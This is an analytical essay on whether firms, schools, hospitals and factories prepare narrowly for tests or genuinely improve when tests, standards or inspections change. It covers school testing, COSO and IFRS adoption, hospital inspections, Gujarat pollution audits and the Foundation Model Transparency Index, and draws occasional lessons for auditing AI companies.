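The institute's staff estimate that the newer passenger-side test saved 185 lives. A good rating on that test was associated with a 3% lower death rate for people wearing seat belts and a 16% lower rate for people without them. These figures are rough because the staff did not adjust them for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight, and nobody else has published an estimate for that test. Still, the evidence for drivers shows that a company can reduce a real danger by preparing narrowly for a test.

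### A school district that changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that they promised not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C. From 1987 it used a similar one, Test B. The district published each school's median score as a grade equivalent, which is the point in school at which that score is typical. A score of 4.3, for example, is typical of a child three months into fourth grade. The third-graders took the test in the spring, when the national average was 3.7.

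The median school scored 4.25 in mathematics in 1986 and 3.7 on the new test in 1987, a drop of about half a school year. Scores rose sharply the next year, and by 1990 the median school scored 4.3. Parents who followed the published results would have seen a bad year and then a recovery.

The drop in 1987 doesn't show much by itself. Teachers and children were less familiar with Test B, but it was also harder to score well on. Publishers calculate grade equivalents by comparing children with a national sample, whose results are called norms. Test B's norms were seven years newer and more demanding, so the same performance earned a lower score.

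In 1990 the researchers therefore gave the old test, Test C, again to 840 children in randomly chosen classrooms at 36 of the district's schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986 on the same test with the same norms, even though the schools' official scores had returned to where they started. Test C had stopped counting in 1986, so this resembles the removal of a requirement.

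Test C still used its older, easier norms in 1990, so its scores had to be converted before they could be compared with Test B's. Its publisher had issued tables for converting scores to newer norms, set within a year of Test B's, and these lowered the median school's score from 3.83 to 3.7. That spring, the district's schools were therefore six months ahead of the national average according to Test B, but exactly at the average according to Test C. In some schools the gap was much wider. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower, though Test B's scale stretches high scores and may account for some of the difference.

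The researchers also checked whether the children had simply not tried on a test that didn't count. A few weeks after the official test, they gave about 136 children a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. If the children had made less effort, or if teachers had drilled them on the exact questions, scores should have dropped. In every subject, scores stayed within one month of the official result. The children's recent practice on a similar test could have hidden a small drop, but probably not a gap of six months.

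The researchers also wrote an alternative test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of questions, some open-ended. Since such questions may be harder for anyone, the researchers used children in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. The study district's children still scored seven months lower in mathematics on the alternative test than on Test B. The children had no trouble with new questions in the same style as Test B's, so they had learned more than a set of particular questions, but some of what they had learned depended on that style.

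The reading results fit this account less well. The median school fell from 3.8 to 3.0 when the district changed tests, a larger drop than in mathematics, but had regained only one month by 1990. On the old test it scored about 3.4, four months lower than in 1986. After the researchers adjusted for the newer norms, though, the median school did no worse on Test C than on Test B. If teachers were preparing children for Test B in reading, the preparation doesn't seem to have worked very well, and the decline on Test C could partly be a real decline in reading. The alternative test showed a gap in reading of only three months.

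A change in who attended the schools can't explain the overall fall in scores on Test C. Scores tended to fall more at schools where minority enrollment rose, but minority enrollment hardly changed on average.

### Phelps's objections

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, objects to nearly every part of this study. It was a conference paper with preliminary findings from one district, and the researchers never turned it into a full publication. They named neither the district nor the tests, so nobody can repeat the study. They withheld the district's name because another district had pulled out a few weeks before testing, fearing political trouble. Phelps replies that naming the tests would not have invaded anyone's privacy, although it might have helped someone guess the district.

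Phelps also doubts that much depended on Test B. Koretz and colleagues describe the testing program only as "perceived as high-stakes" and don't explain what happened to schools with low scores. One of them, Lorrie Shepard, later wrote in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the district was in a state with high-stakes accountability, but she didn't describe the penalties either. Phelps also cites the results on the parallel form. In most experiments, people do noticeably better on a test when the result matters to them. These children did equally well on the official test and the parallel form, so perhaps the official result didn't matter to them, in which case the study can't show what high stakes do. This is a fair point about the children, but pressure on their teachers could have changed months of lessons without making an eight-year-old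 try harder on the day of the test.

In another objection, Phelps asks why anyone would expect two independently written tests to give the same score, or teachers to cover the same topics in 1990 as in 1986. If the third-grade mathematics curriculum had changed in the meantime, scores on the old test would have fallen even if no teacher had prepared students for the new one. This weakens the comparison over time, but it is a poorer explanation for the low scores on the alternative test, because the researchers wrote that test to match both Test B and the district's curriculum.

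Phelps blames inflated scores mainly on cheating and lax security. His evidence comes from John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who found in 1987 that every state was reporting elementary school scores above the national average. Phelps's analysis of 20 states, which he admits is crude, found that inflation was greatest where children's general achievement was lowest and, if anything, smaller in states with a high-stakes test. Cheating may well explain much of the national pattern, but if teachers had leaked the questions in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, scores should have dropped on the parallel form, and they did not.

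### Chicago's two tests

Most of these complaints don't apply to Brian Jacob's research on Chicago, in which he names the city, the tests and the penalties. In the mid-1990s Chicago attached serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which it had used for years. Children in third, sixth and eighth grade who scored too low had to attend summer school, and most of those who failed again had to repeat the year. Schools with very low reading scores went on probation, and their teachers worried about losing their jobs.

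Jacob compared the scores with Chicago's earlier trend, adjusting for changes in the student population. By 2000 they were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading. The mathematics gain is roughly a quarter of the difference between one grade and the next. Scores in other Midwestern cities without such a policy stayed about level, so a general improvement in schooling probably wasn't the cause.

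Chicago's children also took a state test that carried no penalties. Over the 1990s as a whole, they improved about as much on this test as on the Iowa test, which suggests that they really learned more. But they had already been catching up with other Illinois cities on the state test before the policy began, and in third and sixth grade they didn't catch up any faster afterward. This suggests that the policy raised scores on the Iowa test and did little for anything else. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob accepts neither conclusion, because the Iowa test had more plain computation while the state test put more weight on solving problems. Children may also have tried harder on the Iowa test and less hard on the state test once only the Iowa test had consequences.

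Jacob then compared the children's gains by type of question. In mathematics they gained 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Teachers may have concentrated on the first two skills because the Iowa test gave them a lot of weight, and perhaps because they are easier to teach. In reading, the gains were about 5 points on every type of question. Guessing explains little of the improvement, because although children left fewer questions blank, they also got a larger share of their answers right.

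Jacob argues that a gain can be meaningful even if it doesn't carry over to other tests. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful, regardless of how they score on word problems. A stronger driver's side on a RAV4 is also a meaningful gain.

### Preparation and motive

The crash tests and the old school test distinguished what people had prepared for from what they could do more generally, but they didn't show whether people's intentions were good or bad. The RAV4 would have had a weak passenger side whether Toyota's managers had decided that passengers weren't worth the money or had followed the institute's advice to protect drivers first. A teacher in Chicago might have spent more time on computation because they feared losing their job, or because they believed that children who can't multiply will never manage word problems.

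A good result on an unfamiliar test doesn't show motive either. Hyundai may have made both sides of the Tucson strong because its engineers were thinking of passengers, or because building both sides alike was simpler. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the engineers had learned about the passenger side before anyone tested it, and what their managers did when they found out.

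## What do firms do when a standard is replaced and adoption is left to them?

Unlike carmakers and schools, which had no say in whether they were given an unfamiliar test, a company that follows a voluntary standard can ignore a new version, adopt it in full, or adopt it in name only. Accounting researchers have studied two large cases where companies had this choice. In the United States, companies had to decide whether to keep using an internal-control framework after its publisher replaced it. In Europe and elsewhere, companies adopted international accounting standards, some of them years before a law required it.

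### A framework with no enforcer

Internal controls are the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that nobody may both approve a payment and send it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to assess their own controls, and requires many of them to get an outside auditor's opinion as well. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, requires companies to use a "suitable framework" for the assessment. Most chose the 1992 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body.

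COSO published a new version on May 14, 2013. It kept the five components, such as risk assessment and monitoring, but spelled out 17 principles behind them and added 81 "points of focus" to explain the principles. It also covered technology, fraud and governance in more detail. Many of the principles had been implicit in the old version, so the revision partly reworded the standard and partly tightened it. A company with good controls could probably keep most of them, but it still had to check them against the principles and update its documents.

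Until December 15, 2014, companies could use either version if they disclosed which. After that date, COSO considered the old one superseded. The Journal of Accountancy explained at the time that COSO is not a regulator and could not force companies to switch, but that experts expected public companies would not want to rely on a superseded framework.

### Who switched and who stayed

Most firms did switch. *Does Prompt Compliance with the COSO 2013 Framework Signal a Commitment* (Park, Qin and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,911 nonfinancial companies that needed an auditor's opinion on their controls. In their first fiscal year after the deadline, 3,564 of them (91%) used the new framework and 347 still used the old one.

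| | Switched (3,564 firms) | Stayed (347 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a material weakness in controls | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Client of the auditor KPMG | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Median total assets | about $1.6 billion | about $0.9 billion |
| Median number of business and geographic segments | 6 | 9 |
| Net loss over two years | 30.8% | 32.9% |

A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Park and colleagues found that firms reporting one had about two-thirds lower odds of switching, even after they controlled for size, complexity, losses and several other traits. In the same regression, doubling a firm's assets raised the odds by about 30%, and doubling its number of segments roughly halved them. The paper's abstract also lists older firms, more indebted firms and firms in industries prone to lawsuits as more likely to switch, but the regression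 doesn't support any of the three.

An outsider still couldn't learn much about a single firm from its choice. The percentages in the table imply that about 80% of the firms with a reported weakness switched, compared with 92% of the rest. Switching should therefore raise the odds that a firm has no reported weakness by a factor of only about 1.1, while keeping the old standard should raise the odds that it has one by a factor of about 2.4.

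A firm's auditor predicted its choice much better than its controls did. About 29% of KPMG's clients kept the old framework, compared with fewer than 5% of other firms. A COSO board member had told Park and colleagues that KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, did not encourage its clients to adopt early. If KPMG's clients had switched at the same rate as other firms, about 32 of them would have kept the old framework instead of 200. Close to half of the 347 firms that kept it may therefore have done so because of their auditor's attitude. AI companies advised by the same law firm or consultancy could also respond alike to a revised standard, for reasons that have little to do with how they handle safety.

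### Cautious accounts

Park and colleagues wanted to know whether investors could learn anything from the switch that they couldn't learn from the reports on controls. They examined how cautious each firm's accounts were, meaning how readily it recorded probable losses compared with probable gains. The new framework didn't require more cautious accounts, so this is a rough check on something outside the list. Goh and Li had earlier found that firms with material weaknesses kept less cautious accounts, and that firms that had fixed their weaknesses kept more cautious accounts than those that had not.

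Because firms chose whether to switch, those that did might be more cautious for reasons the data don't record. Park and colleagues addressed this with James Heckman's two-stage method. The first stage predicts each firm's chance of switching from its known traits. A firm that switched when its traits suggested it would stay probably had some unrecorded reason, and the method gives it a high value on a variable called the inverse Mills ratio. The second stage compares how cautious the firms that switched and those that stayed are, holding that variable constant.

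The method requires a factor that affects whether a firm switches but is otherwise unrelated to how cautious its accounts are. Park and colleagues used whether the firm was a KPMG client. The table shows how much more cautious the firms that switched were on three measures, before and after the correction.

| Measure of caution | Switchers' lead | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|
| C-score: how much faster bad news than good news reaches earnings at firms of this type | 0.029 | 0.028 |
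| How far profit before depreciation falls short of cash flow, as a share of assets | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| How much more lopsided toward bad results earnings are than cash flows | 0.828 | 0.517 |

Firms that switched were ahead on all three measures, and on a fourth that compares how strongly a falling and a rising share price show up in the same year's earnings. The correction removed almost half of their lead on the second measure, which was then no longer significant at the usual 5% level, and more than a third of their lead on the third. This suggests that much of the raw difference on those two measures comes from the kind of firm that switched.

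The C-score result is the steadiest but probably the least useful for judging a particular firm. Researchers calculate the score from a firm's size, debt and ratio of market value to book value, using weights estimated from all firms in that year. Two firms that match on those three traits get the same score, however differently they keep their books. The third measure draws on five years of results, many from before the switch, so it can't show that the new framework made the switchers cautious, though it may well show that they had been cautious for some time.

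The correction depends on the switch being the only reason KPMG's clients would be more or less cautious than other firms. That may be true, but part of an auditor's job is to influence its clients' accounts. If KPMG was even slightly more lenient or stricter than its rivals, the correction would be inaccurate.

### How investors reacted

Park and colleagues also studied about 17,000 quarterly earnings announcements. When a company's earnings differ from what analysts forecast, its share price usually moves, and it should move more if investors trust the figures. Over the three days around an announcement, investors reacted more strongly to such differences at firms that had switched to the new standard than at firms that had kept the old one.

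The researchers then added announcements going back to 2013 for a difference-in-differences comparison. Before the firms disclosed which framework they had used, investors reacted to the two groups about equally. Afterward, a surprise worth 1% of the share price moved switchers' shares about 0.64 percentage points more than those of firms that stayed, after subtracting the earlier difference. A typical surprise was about 0.2% of the share price, so in most quarters the extra movement was about an eighth of a percentage point. Most of the gap seems to have opened because investors reacted less to the firms that stayed, while their reaction to switchers barely changed. But KPMG audited more than half of the firms that stayed, so anything that made investors doubt its clients in those years could have produced a similar pattern.

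When the researchers left out every firm that had reported a material weakness, the switchers still had somewhat more cautious accounts, and investors still reacted more to their earnings. This is the most interesting test in the study because investors already know about reported weaknesses. Companies don't have to report a weakness that they fix before the end of the year, and earlier research suggests that many firms with weaknesses fail to report them in time. The framework a company named therefore seems to have carried a little information that its report on its controls did not.

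The published version of the study, *Determinants and consequences of noncompliance with the 2013 COSO framework* (Park, Qin and colleagues, 2021), puts more emphasis on the firms that stayed with the old framework. It links staying to scarce resources, financial distress and weak controls, whereas the 2019 version had found no clear link to distress. Firms were less likely to stay if they had larger boards, more accounting expertise on the audit committee, or an auditor that specialized in their industry. Staying also brought more scrutiny from regulators, even though nobody strictly enforced the switch. The evidence on caution now concerns a change, with the published paper reporting only "some evidence" that, after the old framework lapsed, switchers became more cautious relative to the firms that had stayed.

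### Poverty, thoroughness or ceremony

These results appear to support the method. Nobody forced these companies to change, and a company could easily name a new framework, but those that switched promptly had better controls. In Spence's terms, the switch slightly separated firms with strong controls from firms with weak ones, which suggests that switching was somewhat harder for firms with weak controls. Because an auditor was checking, a firm presumably had to do some of the work before it could claim to use the new version.

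But the firms that stayed with the old standard may have found switching harder because they were poor. Someone has to go through the 17 principles, find the gaps and rewrite the documents, and at a small company that person may also be preparing the annual accounts. Having too few staff can also cause weak controls, so a firm like this might care a good deal about accurate accounts and still miss the deadline. Park and colleagues found that weak controls predicted staying with the old standard even among firms of similar size, so size can't be the whole explanation. But size is only a rough measure of resources, and two firms with equal assets can have very different accounting departments.

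Some firms may have delayed because they were being thorough. A company with nine segments has more controls to review than one with six, so a serious review will take it longer. A company that only wants the new standard's name on its report can switch quickly, at least if its auditor doesn't object. Firms that adopt a standard in name only are therefore as likely to be among the 3,564 that switched as among the 347 that stayed with the old one.

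Research on the timing of adoption supports the view that the firms differed before the revision. Udeh (2020), in *Observed effectiveness of the COSO 2013 framework*, compared early, timely and late adopters before, during and after the transition. Timely adopters had fewer material weaknesses than late adopters both before and after the change, so the new framework didn't create the difference. The number of weaknesses among timely adopters rose marginally after the change. The rise could be due to chance, or the firms may have found problems they had missed when they checked their controls against a more explicit list. Udeh leans toward something like the second explanation and suggests that the framework helps because firms keep finding and fixing deficiencies.

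Tadesse, Rosa and Parker (2022), in *The Adoption and Consequences of COSO 2013*, found that firms with control problems, especially in information technology, tended to adopt the framework late. After adopting it, these firms were less likely to report weaknesses in their technology controls. Adoption may have improved those controls, but some firms may have waited to adopt the framework until they had fixed their computer systems.

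*Adopting the 2013 COSO Framework*, an analysis of company filings by the data firm Audit Analytics, is less encouraging. It found 250 companies that switched to the new framework between 2016 and 2017. Of these, 162 had ineffective controls in 2017, and 148 of the 162 had also had ineffective controls the year before, under the old framework. The figures leave out companies that had ineffective controls in 2016 and repaired them by 2017, so they don't show how often controls improved with a switch. Audit Analytics suggests that companies with ineffective controls may lack the resources to adopt the framework or repair their controls.

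Its figures also show that by fiscal 2017, more than 99% of the companies whose auditors gave an opinion on their controls had adopted the new framework, and only two still named the old one. An outsider who looked at these companies after three years would have learned almost nothing from which framework they used. Among companies where only the managers reported on the controls, 70% had adopted the new framework. Companies that don't need an auditor's opinion are generally smaller, so either a lack of money or the lack of an outside check could explain the difference.

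### Serious adopters and label adopters

The COSO research mostly sorted firms by whether and when they switched. To find ceremonial compliance among the firms that switched, a researcher would need to sort them by what else changed at the same time. *Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) did this for international accounting standards.

The standards now called International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are a single set of rules intended to replace each country's own. Multinational companies, mainly European ones, began adopting them voluntarily in the 1990s. In 2002 the European Union decided to require listed companies to use them from 2005. Before that, companies had considerable freedom to decide what adoption meant. According to *IFRS*, a research review by Becker, Bischof and Daske (2021), voluntary adopters' reports were often incomplete, and some companies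 tried to comply with the international and national rules at once. Companies on Germany's New Market, a stock exchange for young firms, complied very poorly with the standards they claimed to follow.

Daske and colleagues expected some firms, which they called "label" adopters, to make very few changes and adopt the standards mostly in name. For other firms, which they called "serious" adopters, the switch could be part of a plan to become more transparent. The researchers couldn't observe managers' plans, so they sorted the firms in three separate ways: by changes around the time of the switch in their incentives to report openly, in their actual reporting behavior, and in the outside conditions that affect their reporting.

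They then looked at two stock market outcomes, liquidity and the cost of capital. Liquidity is how easily investors can buy and sell a share without losing money on the transaction. The cost of capital is the return investors demand for putting money into the company. If a company really becomes more transparent, investors have less reason to fear that the person on the other side of a trade knows something they don't, so liquidity should rise and the cost of capital should fall.

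Across all voluntary adopters, liquidity and the cost of capital changed little in most tests. But serious adopters gained liquidity and their cost of capital fell, while label adopters saw neither benefit. Daske and colleagues found similar results when they sorted firms that were legally required to adopt the standards. Becker and colleagues summarize a study by Kim and colleagues that instead sorted adopters by whether a commercial database listed them as full adopters. It found a significantly lower cost of capital only among the full adopters.

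Daske and colleagues do not attribute the serious adopters' gains to the standards alone. A company that wants foreign investors might start publishing its reports in English, communicate more with the market and adopt international standards within a couple of years. Investors may be responding to any of these changes, and they might have responded in much the same way if the company had kept its national rules but made the other changes. Someone deciding whether a country should require the standards needs to separate these causes. This matters less when judging a company, because a switch made alongside several other demanding changes is better evidence of substantive practice than a switch on its own.

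The classification has a drawback for that purpose because it depends on change. A company that had been open with investors for twenty years would have had little left to change when it adopted the standards, so it could easily be classed as a label adopter, along with companies that had changed nothing because they didn't care. The careful Lab A of the earlier example might also change little after a revision, and an analyst who looked only for change could mistake it for Lab B. The analyst would therefore also need to know how each lab worked before the revision.

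### When everyone had to adopt

Some of the best evidence that willingness mattered comes from Germany, where companies could choose the international standards from 1998 until the law required them in 2005. Becker and colleagues report that Christensen and colleagues (2015) compared companies that had volunteered with companies that waited for the law. The quality of reported earnings improved among the volunteers but only modestly among the rest, even though both groups ended up under the same standards. However, the volunteers chose when to switch, so they may have done so when they were improving their reporting anyway.

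The European requirement also shows that what happens to a firm after a revision can be a poor guide to how the firm responded. In a 2008 study that Becker and colleagues discuss, Daske and others found that liquidity rose on average once the standards became mandatory. The gap between buying and selling prices, for example, narrowed by about 6%. But firms that had adopted the standards voluntarily before the requirement gained the most, and those that the law forced to switch gained the least. The early adopters may have benefited because investors could now compare them with more competitors. Whatever the reason, much of their improvement didn't come from their own response to the new rule.

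Advance notice also made these effects harder to measure. After the European Union announced the requirement in 2002, companies began using the options in their national rules to move closer to the international standards. The 2008 study found that the cost of capital rose in the year of adoption for firms forced by law to switch. When the effect was measured a year earlier, the cost fell by about a quarter of a percentage point, perhaps because investors had already reacted to the coming change.

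A few European countries also substantially strengthened their enforcement of financial reporting rules at about the time the requirement took effect. Christensen and colleagues (2013) compared these countries with the others and concluded that liquidity improved around the adoption of IFRS only where enforcement had been strengthened, even though companies in the other countries had adopted the same standards. New trading platforms and computerized trading were changing stock markets in the same years and may account for some of the improvement.

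## Does practice change when the inspection changes and the rules do not?

When only the checking changes, careful organizations should carry on as before, and those that comply for show should do worse. Researchers have studied surprise inspections at US hospitals and a change in who chose and paid factory auditors in India, and neither case fits this prediction neatly.

### Hospitals in inspection week

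The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects each of them every 18 to 36 months without saying when. Its inspectors watch how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and keep notes. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation and, in extreme cases, close.

Comparing accredited hospitals with others is a poor way to learn what accreditation does for patients. A study in The BMJ compared accredited hospitals with those inspected by state agencies and questioned the value of accreditation. The surgeon Pellegrini (2019) objected that the two groups were too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, while 66% of the accredited ones had more than 100.

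*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared the same hospitals in different weeks. It used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. About 245,000 of these patients were admitted during an inspection week, and about 1.46 million in the three weeks before or after one. The two groups had similar characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures. Since the hospitals didn't choose the inspection week, its timing should be close to random.

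Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death in every 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. At major teaching hospitals the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, an adjusted drop of 0.38 points. The improvement faded soon after the inspectors left, according to Miller's Harvard Medical School article *Under Scrutiny*.

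Fewer patients died while hospitals were being inspected, but Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the measures closest to the inspectors' concerns: a common hospital infection, deaths from cardiac arrest and two standard measures of patient safety. This does not look like ceremonial compliance, in which a hospital should improve on whatever the inspectors look at and its patients should be no better off. Barnett and colleagues suggest that doctors and nurses were more alert. Barnett, like Lazear, compares them to drivers who see a police car, though the hospital staff seem to have become more careful in general, not only about what the inspectors check.

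This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody recorded what the staff did differently. Hospitals know roughly when an inspection is due, so they may have had the checked items in order for months, leaving little to improve that week. Infection rates are also a rough measure of hand-washing and might not reflect one week of cleaner hands. Arora, a doctor quoted in The Rheumatologist, asked whether hospitals were making a concerted effort to follow safe practices or something else was going on. Hospitals at least don't seem to have turned patients away, since the number of admissions didn't change.

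If people perform better in inspected weeks because they are more alert, the gap doesn't make their ordinary work insincere, since no one can stay at their most attentive all year. To interpret the improvement, an outsider has to ask what improved and whether the inspectors would have noticed it.

### Certified firms between audits

Many companies hold certificates from outside auditors who visit only occasionally. Two of the best-known families of standards, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are ISO 9000, for managing quality, and ISO 14001, for managing environmental effects. Both concern how a company organizes its work more than the results it gets. A company can therefore update its records before an audit and ignore its own procedures for much of the year.

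Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, studied certified firms in China. They found that firms chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose, so a certificate alone didn't show how fully a firm complied. This doesn't prove that monitoring made firms comply, since customers who care about quality may look for suppliers that already comply.

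Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared the environmental performance of facilities certified to ISO 14001 with that of uncertified facilities. Certified facilities did no better overall, and only those that had implemented the standard well outperformed uncertified ones. This is much like the split between serious and label adopters of accounting standards, and it has the same weakness as evidence of cause, since good managers may lead a factory both to follow its procedures and to pollute less.

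*Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study set in Greece during its economic crisis, argues that the strength of outside pressure affects whether firms make the standard part of their work, but that the relationship might not be linear.

The kind of pressure matters too. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had committed to policing their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. In Spence's terms, a threat may make the commitment a poorer signal, because careless facilities will make it too.

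Facilities with poor compliance records, the ones a regulator would most like to change, were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organization's own sense of what is right but can't replace enforcement.

### When the factory pays the auditor

Closer inspection helps only if the inspector reports accurately. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm.

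The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and did little more than formally review them.

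*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 factories, run with the regulator's help. The researchers chose about half of the factories at random for a new audit system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The pollution limits stayed the same for everyone.

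Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. This allowed auditors' figures to be compared with independent ones under both systems. The table shows the results for airborne particles, for which the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter.

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Surprise re-checks |
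|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories as over the limit, but 59% of re-checks were over it. Even if that 59% included every factory the auditors failed, more than half of the factories that passed would have failed a re-check. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false passes by about 80%, though the table shows that auditors still reported suspiciously many results just under the limit.

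### What a cluster just inside a limit can mean

Many results just inside a limit are a warning sign, but they don't show who is responsible. The factories could have aimed for the limit because cleaning up further costs money, or the regulator could have set the limit where most factories already were. Duflo and colleagues used re-checks to rule out both explanations in Gujarat. If the factories' real emissions had clustered just under the limit, the engineers who did the re-checks would have found the same cluster.

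Most of the cluster must have come from auditors writing down convenient numbers, rather than from factories polluting less on audit days. Factories knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance, so they may have run their pollution controls that day and switched them off afterward. But factories under the reformed system also knew their dates, and false passes were far rarer there.

Those numbers were also unfair to clean factories. The re-checks found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure properly. A factory that had spent money on cleaner air could end up with the same report as one well over the limit, and a regulator reading the reports could not tell them apart.

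The cluster of blood pressure readings at the British payment target is harder to interpret, because the practices that took the readings also received the payments. Doctors may have treated patients until they reached the target, or repeated the measurement until they got a number that qualified. Independent readings of the same patients soon afterward would help to distinguish the two. If those readings still clustered at the target, that would suggest treatment, while the absence of a cluster would suggest repeated measurement.

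Detecting a cluster also takes more than one result. Even in the Gujarat re-checks, 19% of readings at factories under the old system fell just under the particle limit. Auditors under that system reported such readings about four times as often, so a single one is a reason to look again but hardly proof. If the readings were independent, three out of three would fall there by chance less than 1% of the time. An AI company that reports a single score just below its own limit gives outsiders much less evidence than several such scores would.

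### The same auditors under two systems

Auditors' honesty depended heavily on who paid them and whether anyone might check their work, so a few corrupt firms do not explain the false reports. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the reformed system.

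Because the reform came as a package, the experiment can't show which part had the most effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Tentative evidence suggests that the re-checks helped too. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked at a factory under the old system reported more accurately at other factories under that system, presumably because they realized they could be re-checked again.

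If an organization's results get worse when the inspection changes, the previous auditor may have been lenient and the organization's work may not have changed. Outside audits planned for AI companies would be ambiguous in the same way if each company picks and pays its own auditor. One remedy is to have someone else repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

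### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the factories had a history of violations.

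The factories faced no new limit, so at least some of them had been polluting more because they could count on a lenient audit. The reduction in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was over the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a factory was at more than ten times the limit. Once the reports became more truthful, the worst polluters therefore had a good reason to clean up, while factories slightly over the limit had very little. Judging the reform by its pass rate would have missed most of its effect, because a factory that went from twelve times the limit to six still failed.

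## What happened when the AI transparency index changed its criteria?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index replaced most of its criteria in 2025. The index scores AI companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT run it, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the results. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point, cover the data, labor and computing power that went into a model, the model itself and its risks, and how people use it after release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the only penalty for a low score is bad publicity.

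The index measures disclosure, not safety. In 2024 the company AI21 Labs earned a point for stating that it did not filter harmful material out of its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024). A company that filtered its data carefully without saying so would have earned no point. A revision of this index can therefore show, at most, whether a company is generally open or has learned which disclosures earn points.

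### Three editions

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information about 10 companies. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators and the standard for awarding a point, but asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58.

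*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then rewrote the list of indicators, keeping only nine unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. The 13 companies scored about 41 on average. The table shows the nine companies in both of the last two editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
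| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Wan and colleagues list six of these falls but leave out AI21's. They also give Anthropic's score as 43 and Meta's as 28 in one passage, but the 13 scores average to the published 40.69 only if Anthropic scored 46 and Meta 31.

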